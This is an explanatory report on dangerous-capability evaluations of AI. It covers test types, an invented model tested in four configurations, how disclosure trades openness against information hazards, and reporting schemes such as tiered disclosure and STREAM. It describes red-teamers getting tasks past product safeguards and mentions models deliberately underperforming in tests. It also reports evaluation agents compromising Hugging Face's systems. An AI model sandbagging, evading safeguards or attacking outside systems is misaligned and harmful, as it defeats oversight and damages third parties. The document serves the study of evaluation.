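# Evaluating high-risk AI: what to disclose, how to test complete systems and how to divide the budget

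## What dangerous-capability tests measure

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model, or a product built around one, can do something that would enable severe harm. They usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers run these tests before releasing a new model and often while developing it. Government bodies and independent groups run others. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model, release it with stronger protections or to fewer people, or hold it back.

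Several large developers have written safety frameworks, which set out in advance what they will do if a test finds a dangerous ability. The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, the levels at which a developer has said it will apply stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical, for each area it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a stated goal. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical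 one. It can still release a model at either level if it judges the safeguards good enough.

A test score alone does not determine whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. OpenAI decides in advance what level on its automated tests would indicate that a model has crossed one. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results along with everything else known about the model. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that deeper investigation is needed. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

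On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical cyber threshold. The company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions first. It released the model on 3 September. The thresholds may change, because OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

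### Kinds of test, and who runs them

The cheapest test is a question set, or benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions with a standard and usually automatic way of marking the answers. Evaluators can repeat it on every new version and compare models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, and adds that benchmarks cannot serve every purpose. A low score is mainly useful for comparison. If a new model does consistently worse on biology questions than one already judged safe to release, its developer has some reason to think it safe too. A high score is hard to interpret, because answering questions about biology is a long way from making a weapon.

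Agent tasks come closer to the feared activity. The evaluator gives the model a goal and a practice environment, such as a small isolated computer network with planted flaws, and the model issues commands, reads the results and tries again. But more can go wrong with the measurement. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, leaves agent tests to other guides because such tests raise extra problems with reliability, the software around the model and the isolated environment.

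In red-teaming, people play the attacker and look for any way to get the model or product to help with something harmful, including ways that benchmark designers didn't anticipate. This is a good way to find problems but a poor way to quantify them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published a taxonomy of pre-release tests in its December 2024 *Issue Brief*. The brief treats red-teaming partly as a way to find risks that evaluators can then measure more systematically.

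In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model, and a control group attempts it with other resources, typically a web search. The difference in success between the groups is the model's contribution, or uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes this as a shift from asking whether a model ever produces dangerous content to asking whether it increases the harm its users can do. A model may provide alarming facts, but the uplift is small if users could have found them with any search engine.

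Developers often start with the least expensive of these methods and work up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a sequence that starts with benchmark comparisons against older models. If those cannot rule out danger, evaluators test for "bottleneck" skills, which domain experts believe attackers must have to cause serious harm but now lack. Laboratory technique is the standard example for biological weapons. If the model seems to remove every bottleneck the experts can name, evaluators may simulate a large part of the threat, for example by having novices attempt a stand-in for all the steps of an attack, with and without the model. The Forum warns that real assessments seldom follow this sequence neatly.

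Developers do much of this testing themselves but rely increasingly on outsiders. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models in partnership with US developers, and private evaluators do similar work under agreements with the companies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) finds that such evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. Each of these limits makes a test more likely to miss a dangerous capability the model has (a false negative).

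### One model in four configurations

An invented example can explain most of the field's vocabulary. Suppose a developer has trained a model named Larch and wants to know how well it can break into computers. The testers prepare 40 practice machines, each with a planted flaw and a hidden file. Each machine is one task, which Larch solves if it retrieves the file. Each attempt at a task is called a run.

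The testers begin with the bare model, calling Larch directly without any of the software or protections of a product. Larch receives a description of the machine and writes one reply, which a tester carries out. Because Larch cannot inspect the machine, its replies are mostly guesses, and it solves 3 of the 40 tasks.

Next the testers give Larch tools, which are functions outside the model that it can use, such as a command line or a browser. This requires a scaffold (some evaluators call it a harness), the program that turns a model into an agent. The scaffold passes Larch the task, runs its commands, returns the output and stores notes, repeating the loop until Larch finds the file or uses up its token allowance. The allowance limits how much text Larch can read and produce in one run, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With an allowance of one million tokens, Larch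 solves 14 tasks.

Some of the 26 failures are refusals. Larch was trained to decline requests that look like hacking, and that training applies wherever the model is called from. So the testers switch to a variant that almost never refuses, rewrite the prompts, improve the scaffold and raise the allowance to ten million tokens. The score rises to 24. Drawing out the most a model can do in this way is called elicitation.

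Finally, they test Larch as customers will use it, inside a coding assistant. The developer has added safeguards beyond the trained refusals: classifiers that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, and a smaller token allowance. Red-teamers disguise the same 40 tasks as ordinary work and get 2 of them past the safeguards.

| Configuration of Larch | Tools and scaffold | Token allowance per run | Safeguards | Tasks solved |
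|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | None | One reply | Trained refusals | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Simple agent | Command line, basic scaffold | 1 million | Trained refusals | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Full elicitation | Command line, improved scaffold | 10 million | Almost none | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Product | Coding assistant | 200,000 | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring | 2 of 40 (5%) |

Each row is a configuration, a specific combination of model, scaffold, tools, token allowance and safeguards. The last three rows are AI systems, meaning the model together with what surrounds it. Larch scores 60% in one row and 5% in another, so readers need to know the configuration to interpret either score.

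People who argue over whether to test models or systems often call the first row the "base model", but "bare model" is clearer because "base model" already has another meaning in machine learning. It refers to a model that has been trained on large amounts of text but not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. Such a model continues text and is bad at carrying out tasks, so testing it may reveal little. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy places tests of maximum capability after instruction fine-tuning and before safety guardrails are added, when models are usually at their most powerful.

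### Capable hands and ordinary users

The third row of the table covers the most that Larch could do for a skilled and determined person, and the fourth covers what this product will do for the people who use it, some of them hostile. The Frontier Model Forum calls tests of the first kind maximal capability evaluations, which establish what protections a model needs. It calls tests of the second kind safeguard evaluations, which help decide whether to deploy the model with those protections in place.

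The two answers are easy to confuse. A developer who reports only the 5% may have either a weak model or a strong one behind good filters, and these call for different precautions. If someone gets round the filters or steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the 5% no longer applies. The 60% does not show that a customer can break into six machines in ten. OpenAI's account of Astra contains figures of both kinds, and readers could not work out one from the other. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, though OpenAI noted that its capability results reflected a special access tier for security work, not the default product. In separate trials with prompts meant to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests.

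To measure what a model can do in capable hands, OpenAI tries to approximate everything its assumed adversary could extract. Its framework calls for the highest-capability settings, a variant that almost never refuses and the best scaffolds available, plus fine-tuning if the company plans to publish the weights. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound. Larch can solve at least the 24 tasks it completed, but its 16 failures are much weaker evidence that it can't solve the others. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, go further and argue that such tests can never establish an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited all of a model's capabilities. They cite a cyber benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of flaw, and 71% after other researchers built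 a better scaffold.

The usual reply is that a test for misuse need only find what plausible attackers could get a model to do, not the most it can do. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to match their effort to the resources and alternatives of realistic adversaries, leave a margin for better techniques, and consider giving results an expiry date. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at eliciting a model's capabilities. A developer's staff probably do outperform an amateur, who lacks access to the low-refusal variant. Their advantage shrinks or disappears against a state intelligence service, or against anyone once the weights are public. A model's failure on a test can therefore be decent evidence about what amateurs could do with it but poor evidence about what states could do. It is weaker still as evidence about what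 a model might do on its own, because the model might use abilities the testers never found or deliberately underperform during testing. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), established methods still cannot provide high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risk.

Full elicitation is also dangerous because it means running a capable agent with some of its protections off. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) notes that such tests can harm organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model. This had already happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

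The question about the product is easier in one way, because the product exists and has definite settings. But both the product and its use change after launch. Attackers look for new ways past the safeguards, honest customers do things no tester imagined, and the developer may add a tool or change a filter a month later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some faults may appear only in real use, so tests before release would miss them.

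### The 2024 advice and what it left open

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, published a short list of best practices on 31 July 2024 in its *Issue Brief* on early safety evaluations. The brief advised evaluators to test systems as well as models, since safeguards change behaviour and customers rarely use a model without them. It also advised them to test both intended use and deliberate abuse, and to consider measuring risk against what people can already do with a search engine. It recommended a "nuanced approach" to publication because openness lets outside experts reproduce and judge a test, but can also spread hazardous information, help developers game the test and leak the questions into the training data of future models.

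The advice was sound but incomplete. It gave no method for choosing which systems to test, or how many, or for deciding what to do when tests of the model and the complete system support different decisions. Its one concrete proposal on transparency was to publish some of the test questions and keep the rest hidden. This protects the test but does not help a developer decide what to reveal about a dangerous result, or to whom.

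An evaluator has to settle these matters together, along with the cost. Larch's testers could combine two variants of the model, three scaffolds, three token allowances and two safeguard settings, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 configurations. With 40 tasks and five runs of each, one configuration takes 200 runs and the full set takes 7,200. At a hypothetical $20 a run, the full set would cost $144,000. A budget of $30,000 pays for only seven configurations, and someone must choose them before knowing which of the 36 would score highest.

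This choice then carries over into the model report, where a developer describes a model and its safety tests. If the report gives the 60% result along with the scaffold, the allowance and the number of runs, an outside expert can ask whether a better scaffold would have reached 80% and, with enough access, try it. If the developer reports only that Larch stayed below the threshold, readers cannot tell whether the testers ran the test in the third row of the table or stopped at the first.

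## What publishing a result helps and what it endangers

If Larch's developer publishes the configuration behind a score, outsiders can check the test for mistakes, such as a scaffold that mangled the model's commands. Checking matters most when a developer claims that a model can't do something, because a low score could come from a badly run test rather than a harmless model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* notes that some experts want more openness for such claims than for others.

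Readers also need to know how much of a score could be luck. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. On a new set of similar questions, it could plausibly score from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

Other evaluators can also repeat the test, which sometimes exposes errors that nobody would spot by reading the published result. To repeat it, they need the exact model version, the prompts, the settings and the marking scheme. If a second language model did the marking, they also need to know which model it was and what instructions it had.

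Publication can also help defenders. If a company learns that a new model can exploit a common kind of software flaw, it has a reason to fix its own systems sooner. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains that the size of this benefit varies by field. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically. But when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some viruses are even harder to defend against. A published warning about cyberattacks will therefore usually help defenders more than one about pathogens.

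Governments can use results to compare models, prepare for new threats and decide whether to intervene. A government with its own testing agreement may get the results privately, so public results matter more to legislators, courts and countries without one.

### How true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. It classifies these hazards by how the information travels and by the kind of damage it does. The table lists Bostrom's six modes of travel, each with an invented example from AI evaluation.

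| Hazard | What creates the risk | Example from an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details, such as a blueprint | A transcript that contains a working attack |
| Idea | A general idea, even without details | News that a model can do something experts thought impossible |
| Attention | Notice drawn to a potent idea that is already public | A report that singles out one route as the most worrying |
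| Template | An example that others imitate | A way of organising several agents that attackers copy |
| Signalling | Conduct that gives away a hidden fact about someone | A developer's silence about one test, from which readers infer a high score |
| Evocation | A vivid presentation that stirs harmful states of mind | A dramatic account of a simulated attack |

Bostrom's "Information Hazards" sorts the harms information can do into six groups: gains to enemies and competitors, disruption of markets and social norms, irrationality and error, harm to things people value (such as privacy or suspense), failures of information systems, and dangers from technological progress itself. Most worries about publishing evaluations belong to the first group, but the paper also lists information-burying, where irrelevant material makes relevant material harder to find. For example, a developer that publishes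 300 pages on a model can bury the one test that went badly.

Attention hazards are easy to underrate because they can arise without a secret getting out. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible routes and doesn't know which would work. A list of the abilities that worry experts most shortens the search, even if every fact on it is already public. Trying to suppress information is also risky, since a clumsy attempt draws attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

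How much an attacker gains from a publication also depends on the attacker's skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are competent enough to use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A scientific insight mostly helps strong teams that had come close to discovering it, while finished code helps weaker teams, since a strong team could write the code from the paper.

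Publishing test questions can also ruin the test. AI companies train models on text from the internet, so published questions may end up in the training data, and a later model may do well because it has seen the answers, which evaluators call contamination. Some evaluators add a distinctive string of characters to their files so that developers can filter them out, but this works only if developers do so. A developer can also deliberately tune a model to a known test, for example by training it on thousands of similar generated questions. ISED concludes that evaluators can reduce contamination substantially only by withholding a large proportion of the questions.

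The direction of the error depends on what the test measures. Contamination of a capability test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which may waste its developer's time and money. Tuning a model to a test of refusals makes it look safer than it is, as would training it to fail known questions about weapons while leaving the underlying ability intact. Making a model look too safe is the worse error, because it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak protections.

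### Security reasons and business reasons

Developers have other motives for secrecy. An elicitation method may be valuable to competitors, and a bad result may embarrass the company or frighten its customers. Bostrom classes these as intellectual property hazards and embarrassment hazards. They threaten the company rather than the public, but the company has an incentive to present them as public dangers. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders who defend secrecy.

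Security and commercial reasons for withholding information often appear together. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, recommends keeping details of training data private because of misuse, attention hazards and "proprietary concerns", without saying how much each contributes. One way to separate these motives is to ask whether the developer would share the information in confidence with a government laboratory or a vetted outside expert. A developer worried only about attackers should usually agree, unless even a small chance of a leak would be intolerable. If it refuses, commercial motives become more likely. Publishing methods when the results are flattering, but citing security to withhold them when they are not, also suggests commercial motives.

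A third reason for some secrecy is that staff deciding whether a model is dangerous might argue less freely if they expected outsiders to read every word. Bostrom cites a study that found evidence that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. This is a reason to protect internal deliberations, but not to withhold the results.

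### Deciding item by item

A developer can publish some parts of an evaluation and withhold others. Outsiders can learn a lot about the model from the headline result, which gives an attacker little practical help. Experts can judge whether the test was relevant from the threat model, which describes who might attack, by what route and where the AI would help, but a detailed threat model comes close to an attack plan. A few harmless sample tasks show readers what the test was like. The full set may contain hazardous answers, and it loses its value as a test once models have trained on it.

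Deciding whether to publish the elicitation method is harder, because outsiders need it to judge whether the testers tried hard enough, but an attacker could use it to get more out of the same model. The Forum reports that many experts favoured publishing such methods, but they reached no consensus. It suggests publishing something more general, such as the hours spent or the fact that the model had tools. Transcripts, the complete records of what a model wrote and did, are the best evidence of why it failed or succeeded, but they are also the most likely to contain a working attack.

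A simple rule covers all of these. Publish an item if

**B > Δp × H**

where B is the expected benefit of publishing, Δp is the amount by which publication raises the probability of serious misuse, and H is the harm such misuse would do. B includes help to defenders and subtracts side costs, such as replacing a spoiled test. Suppose Larch's developer puts H at $1 billion and makes the following invented estimates.

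| Item | B | Δp | Δp × H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result and configuration | $2 million | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | Publish |
| Four sample tasks | $400,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $50,000 | Publish |
| All 40 tasks | $100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $200,000 | Withhold |
| Detailed threat model | $300,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $500,000 | Withhold |
| Elicitation method | $800,000 | 1 in 500 | $2 million | Withhold |
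| Unedited transcripts | $700,000 | 1 in 400 | $2.5 million | Withhold |

The full task set would be worth $600,000 to outsiders, but writing replacements would cost $500,000, so B is only $100,000.

Nobody can measure Δp well, because serious misuse is rare, attackers don't explain where they got their ideas, and no one can observe what would have happened without the publication. H is nearly as uncertain, because a few extreme outcomes account for much of it. Even estimating B requires guessing whether outside scrutiny would have stopped a bad decision. The cost of replacing the tasks is about the only quantity the developer can estimate reasonably well.

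The arithmetic still shows which decisions depend on the guesses. The headline result is safe to publish unless Δp is above 1 in 500, twenty times the estimate. The decision on the elicitation method flips if Δp is below 1 in 1,250, which no expert can reliably distinguish from 1 in 500. If the worst case were a pandemic costing $100 billion, the estimated Δp would give the headline result an expected harm of $10 million, enough to withhold even that result under the rule. This is one reason to be more cautious with biological results than with most cyber results.

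An evaluator can also misuse the rule by reasoning that somebody else will publish soon, so Δp is close to zero. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone in the field could make it at once. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. A developer can also usually share an item without publishing it. If showing it to selected experts, as the Forum's tiered scheme proposes, would bring most of the benefit, B should count only what publication would add.

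### When several people can publish

The rule assumes that one person decides, but several evaluators may independently find the same way to get dangerous help from a public model, and any of them can reveal it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that people in this position will act too often even if they all want only the common good. Each estimates the value of publishing, some estimates are too high, and the result becomes public if even one person's estimate is high enough for them to publish.

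Suppose the item is in fact too dangerous to publish, and each of N evaluators has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

**P = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

If each of ten evaluators independently has a probability p = 5% of publishing, the chance that none publishes is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. With twenty evaluators, this rises to about 64%.

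The paper derives p from the distribution of people's errors. Let V* be the true value of publishing, which is negative here, and let each person's estimate equal V* plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, an estimate is positive with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). When the errors are normally distributed and V* is one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16%, and with four people the chance that at least one publishes by mistake is about one half.

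The 40% figure assumes that the ten evaluators make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same adviser and make the same mistake, the chance stays at 5%. Real cases probably lie between these figures, because experts read the same literature but don't always agree. The formula also assumes that every evaluator has the item and is free to publish it. That fits researchers studying a model anyone can download better than it fits contractors bound by confidentiality agreements.

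The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one reviewer can veto publication. If ten reviewers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a useful item too dangerous, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will block it. Adding more reviewers with vetoes raises that chance.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The evaluators can pool their evidence, although sharing it may itself be the hazard. Someone who can't consult the others can imagine being the only one in favour and ask what the rest may have noticed. In one version of their model, where the errors in the estimates vary as much as the true values, each person in a group of two should act only if they estimate the value at above 0.54 standard deviations. In a group of four, the threshold is 1. The group can also vote. If each of the ten evaluators has an independent 5% chance of making the mistake,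 the chance that six or more make it is about three in a million. Shared errors would make it much higher.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses the main objection to its argument, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. The paper replies that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the curse may have done some good in societies that were too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, responds that those other reasons still exist, including punishment of dissenters and loyalty to one's group. This is a good point about an evaluator who depends on a developer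 for access, and so already has strong reasons to keep quiet, but it applies less to a hobbyist who has a new attack method and an audience.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. That December a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the methods and data needed to repeat the work. Scientists and health officials who needed the full papers were supposed to get them, but nobody set up a workable system for choosing those people and keeping the papers confidential.

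Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012, initially for 60 days but eventually for about a year. In February, a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The advisory board then reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. No one has publicly linked an attack to either paper, but such attacks are rare anyway, so this is weak evidence that publication was safe.

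In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to contain a data hazard after the idea was already public. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011, and the dispute gave it far more publicity. An AI developer faces the same problem once it has announced that a model crossed a threshold. The failed plan for restricted sharing is also relevant, because anyone who wants to share details with experts but not the public needs a system for doing so before the dispute begins.

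The two cases differ in other ways. Repeating the flu work took a specialised laboratory and years of training, whereas someone with access to a model may be able to copy an elicitation method in an afternoon. However, a company can change a model it hosts after learning of a weakness, but nobody can patch a virus or recall a downloaded model. The journals that decided whether to publish the flu work also had no product to sell, while an AI developer often decides what to publish about its own product.

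### GPT-2

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is a closer precedent in subject, but the stakes were much lower. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the trained model because of possible malicious uses, calling this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model but, as the digital-rights group EFF noted, also withheld the training code and the full dataset. EFF thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not withholding the model was right, and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

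OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile it gave four research institutions access to study misuse, bias and detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports a Cornell study in which readers rated hand-picked fake news from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75%, close to that for real *New York Times* articles. The paper also describes a detector OpenAI built, which recognised the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy, though its performance depended on how the text had been generated.

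Delaying GPT-2's release did not stop others from building similar models. Two master's students at Brown University built and published one, partly to show that others could do so. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but, after talking to other researchers, decided not to publish. By November other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI still finished its staged release to provide a test case.

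OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attributed these discussions to media coverage of the original announcement, and they had declined by mid-May. If that explanation is right, the warning in the announcement created an attention hazard, though apparently a small one, because the people involved showed little technical skill. The monitoring could not rule out use by states or sophisticated criminals.

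This record doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile. Misuse would have been minimal if caution had worked, but also if the model had never been very dangerous. The studies of detection and credibility were valuable, but OpenAI might have got them without withholding anything. The case also concerned a model's weights, which are useful immediately, whereas an evaluation report mostly contains knowledge that someone still has to apply. It does show that a delay gains time only while others can't reproduce the item and nobody leaks it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after the company behind it began offering hosted access.

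### Openness and restraint

The best argument for openness is that it improves the safety decision itself. The developer has money at stake, chooses the test and interprets the result, so outsiders are the people most likely to notice a poor test or a mistaken interpretation. Vetted reviewers can check the work in private, but they may fear losing access if they report something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* raised this problem with staged releases and proposed that a neutral board, rather than the developer, choose who gets early access. Without some such protection, private review is a poor substitute for publication.

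A second argument for openness is that capable attackers will discover dangerous methods anyway, so secrecy mainly hinders defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that an intelligence service may need no help, but many weaker groups would benefit from a ready-made method. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They wrote before the current generation of models and mainly about attacks on social trust, such as voice impersonation, so their conclusion is less certain for cyber evaluations, where defenders can often patch the flaws.

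The case for withholding a result is that a developer can publish it later, but cannot take back a method that thousands of people have downloaded. When the worst outcome is a pandemic, even a small increase in its probability can outweigh years of scientific benefit. But secrecy can also do irreversible damage. If outsiders never see that a test was flawed, the developer may release a dangerous model to millions of people or publish weights that it cannot recall. Bostrom adds that exceptions to truthful reporting can weaken the norm, and he thinks this may be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness.

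Both arguments are stronger for some items than for others. Publication can't be undone, but that is a weak reason to hide a score or its margin of error. The need for scrutiny is likewise a weak reason to post a working attack. ISED recommends maximum transparency by default, with exceptions for hazardous datasets, methods of defeating safeguards and questions that could contaminate later tests. Under that default, a developer that wants to withhold something must justify it, which seems right for headline results and configurations. Elicitation methods remain difficult because, to tell whether a low score means anything, an outsider may need the same details that would help an attacker.

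## What to tell the public, trusted experts and governments

An elicitation method that is too dangerous to publish may still be safe to share with a government laboratory, so the main proposals for reporting evaluations sort information by audience. They disagree about which items each audience should get and what a developer should do when it can't tell whether an item is dangerous.

### The Forum's three tiers

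In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers of disclosure for tests of whether AI could help someone misuse biology. Anyone can see the public tier. The middle tier goes to trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and important suppliers. The private tier goes only to those responsible for guarding against the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. Some items may move to another tier depending on the result.

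| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Public | Research question; scientific field; general methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' background; models tested*; sample tasks*; method of analysis*; main findings*; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation*; how the testers enhanced the model* |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities*; training data; private datasets |

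For a benchmark, the Forum wants evaluators to publish at least one sample question as well as the headline score. They can remove details such as the name of a virus if necessary. The Forum also wants the public tier to include the scores of any human participants and the level of risk before and after the developer adds safeguards.

The middle tier, for trusted experts, holds much of what an expert would need to judge the test. The Forum would share the detailed methods of uplift studies only at this tier or keep them fully private, although these studies come closest to measuring what a real user could do. For the gravest threats, it would withhold most of the full threat model from even trusted experts.

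The private tier includes any specific method for making a particular model produce hazardous information. The evaluator can share the method more widely once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months. A time limit makes more sense for a model the developer hosts than for one that people have already downloaded. The evaluator can immediately warn trusted networks that some model has a weakness, without naming the model or the method.

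### When the result changes the audience

Evaluators normally name the model they tested. But if a model is unusually good at producing harmful information and has poor safeguards, attackers could learn from the report which model to use. The Forum would withhold the name unless the model is already public, in which case outside security experts may be able to help.

The experts who want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability argue that outsiders need to check the claim and that, if it is true, describing the test gives an attacker less to exploit. The Forum accepts that a developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk if the model has crossed a capability threshold.

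The argument about attackers depends on the developer's claim being true. If the testers elicited the model's capabilities poorly, a detailed account of the test could help an attacker who does it better. The account may also be useful to attackers when a more capable model comes out. The argument about checking is stronger because it applies whether or not the claim is true.

Publishing less after a test finds a model dangerous could also leave governments and other companies without details when they most need them. The Forum's scheme is only a recommendation, so developers don't have to share those details privately. A developer could reduce this problem by announcing before the test what it will share, and with whom, for each possible outcome.

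The dispute over disclosing elicitation methods is mostly about low scores. If Larch has crossed a threshold, a better scaffold can't overturn that finding, so the public has less need to know exactly how the testers obtained it. If Larch scored low, the number of hours testers worked, which the Forum suggests publishing instead of their methods, is weak evidence of good elicitation, because they could have worked 300 hours with a bad scaffold.

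### What STREAM requires

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a more detailed standard for what developers' model reports should disclose about benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what the developer must report |
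|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What score would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Whether anyone checked an automatic marker against human experts, and how often they agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The prompts, tools, scaffold and resource limits |
| Model performance | 3 | The margin of error and the number of runs |
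| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were and how the evaluators recruited them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. For threat relevance, for example, the minimum is to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. For full credit, the developer must also give the actual score ranges, justify them and state whether it chose them before the test. A report gets 1 point for fully satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for meeting only the minimum and 0 otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders have enough information to scrutinise the tests only if the report fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

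Some criteria cover the decision to release the model. The developer must state how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what they meant. It must also predict how much better the model might do within three to six months, as people find better ways to use it.

All this has to appear in the model report itself. A developer that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's paper. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test. Such a description still helps readers see that the test was bad, but a high STREAM score is not evidence that a model is safe. The standard doesn't fully cover red-teaming or uplift studies, though it includes some preliminary advice on the latter.

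Developers can leave hazardous details out of the public report without losing marks if they give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. For instance, if a prompt is too dangerous to print, the third party can confirm that the testers' elicitation was rigorous.

Giving the elicitation details to a third party is a better compromise than publishing the number of hours, but it depends on the third party's competence and independence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that outside evaluators have no uniform rules, hold less power than the companies they assess and face potential conflicts of interest. The public learns very little from a statement that an evaluator received the details, and much more if the evaluator describes what it checked and what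 it thought was missing.

### One biology test under both schemes

Suppose Larch's developer wants to know whether Larch could help novices work out why a laboratory experiment failed. The developer writes 120 private short-answer questions and has another model mark the answers. Before the test, it decides that a score below 40%, the average for biology undergraduates, would rule out the dangerous ability.

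Larch gets 78 questions right, or 65%, with a margin of error from about 56% to 73%. Twelve specialists average 52%. The testers also find a way to phrase requests that gets past Larch's refusals. The developer still concludes that Larch is below its biological threshold, because expert red-teamers found its longer plans unreliable.

| Item | Forum's tiers | STREAM | What a public reader can judge |
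|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the test | Public | Type of attacker, route and ability | Whether the question matters |
| Full threat model | Trusted networks | Only the outline above | Little about whether the test covers the hardest steps |
| The 120 questions | Private, except for a harmless or redacted sample | Number of questions, a sample with an answer, and how typical it is | Roughly how hard the test is |
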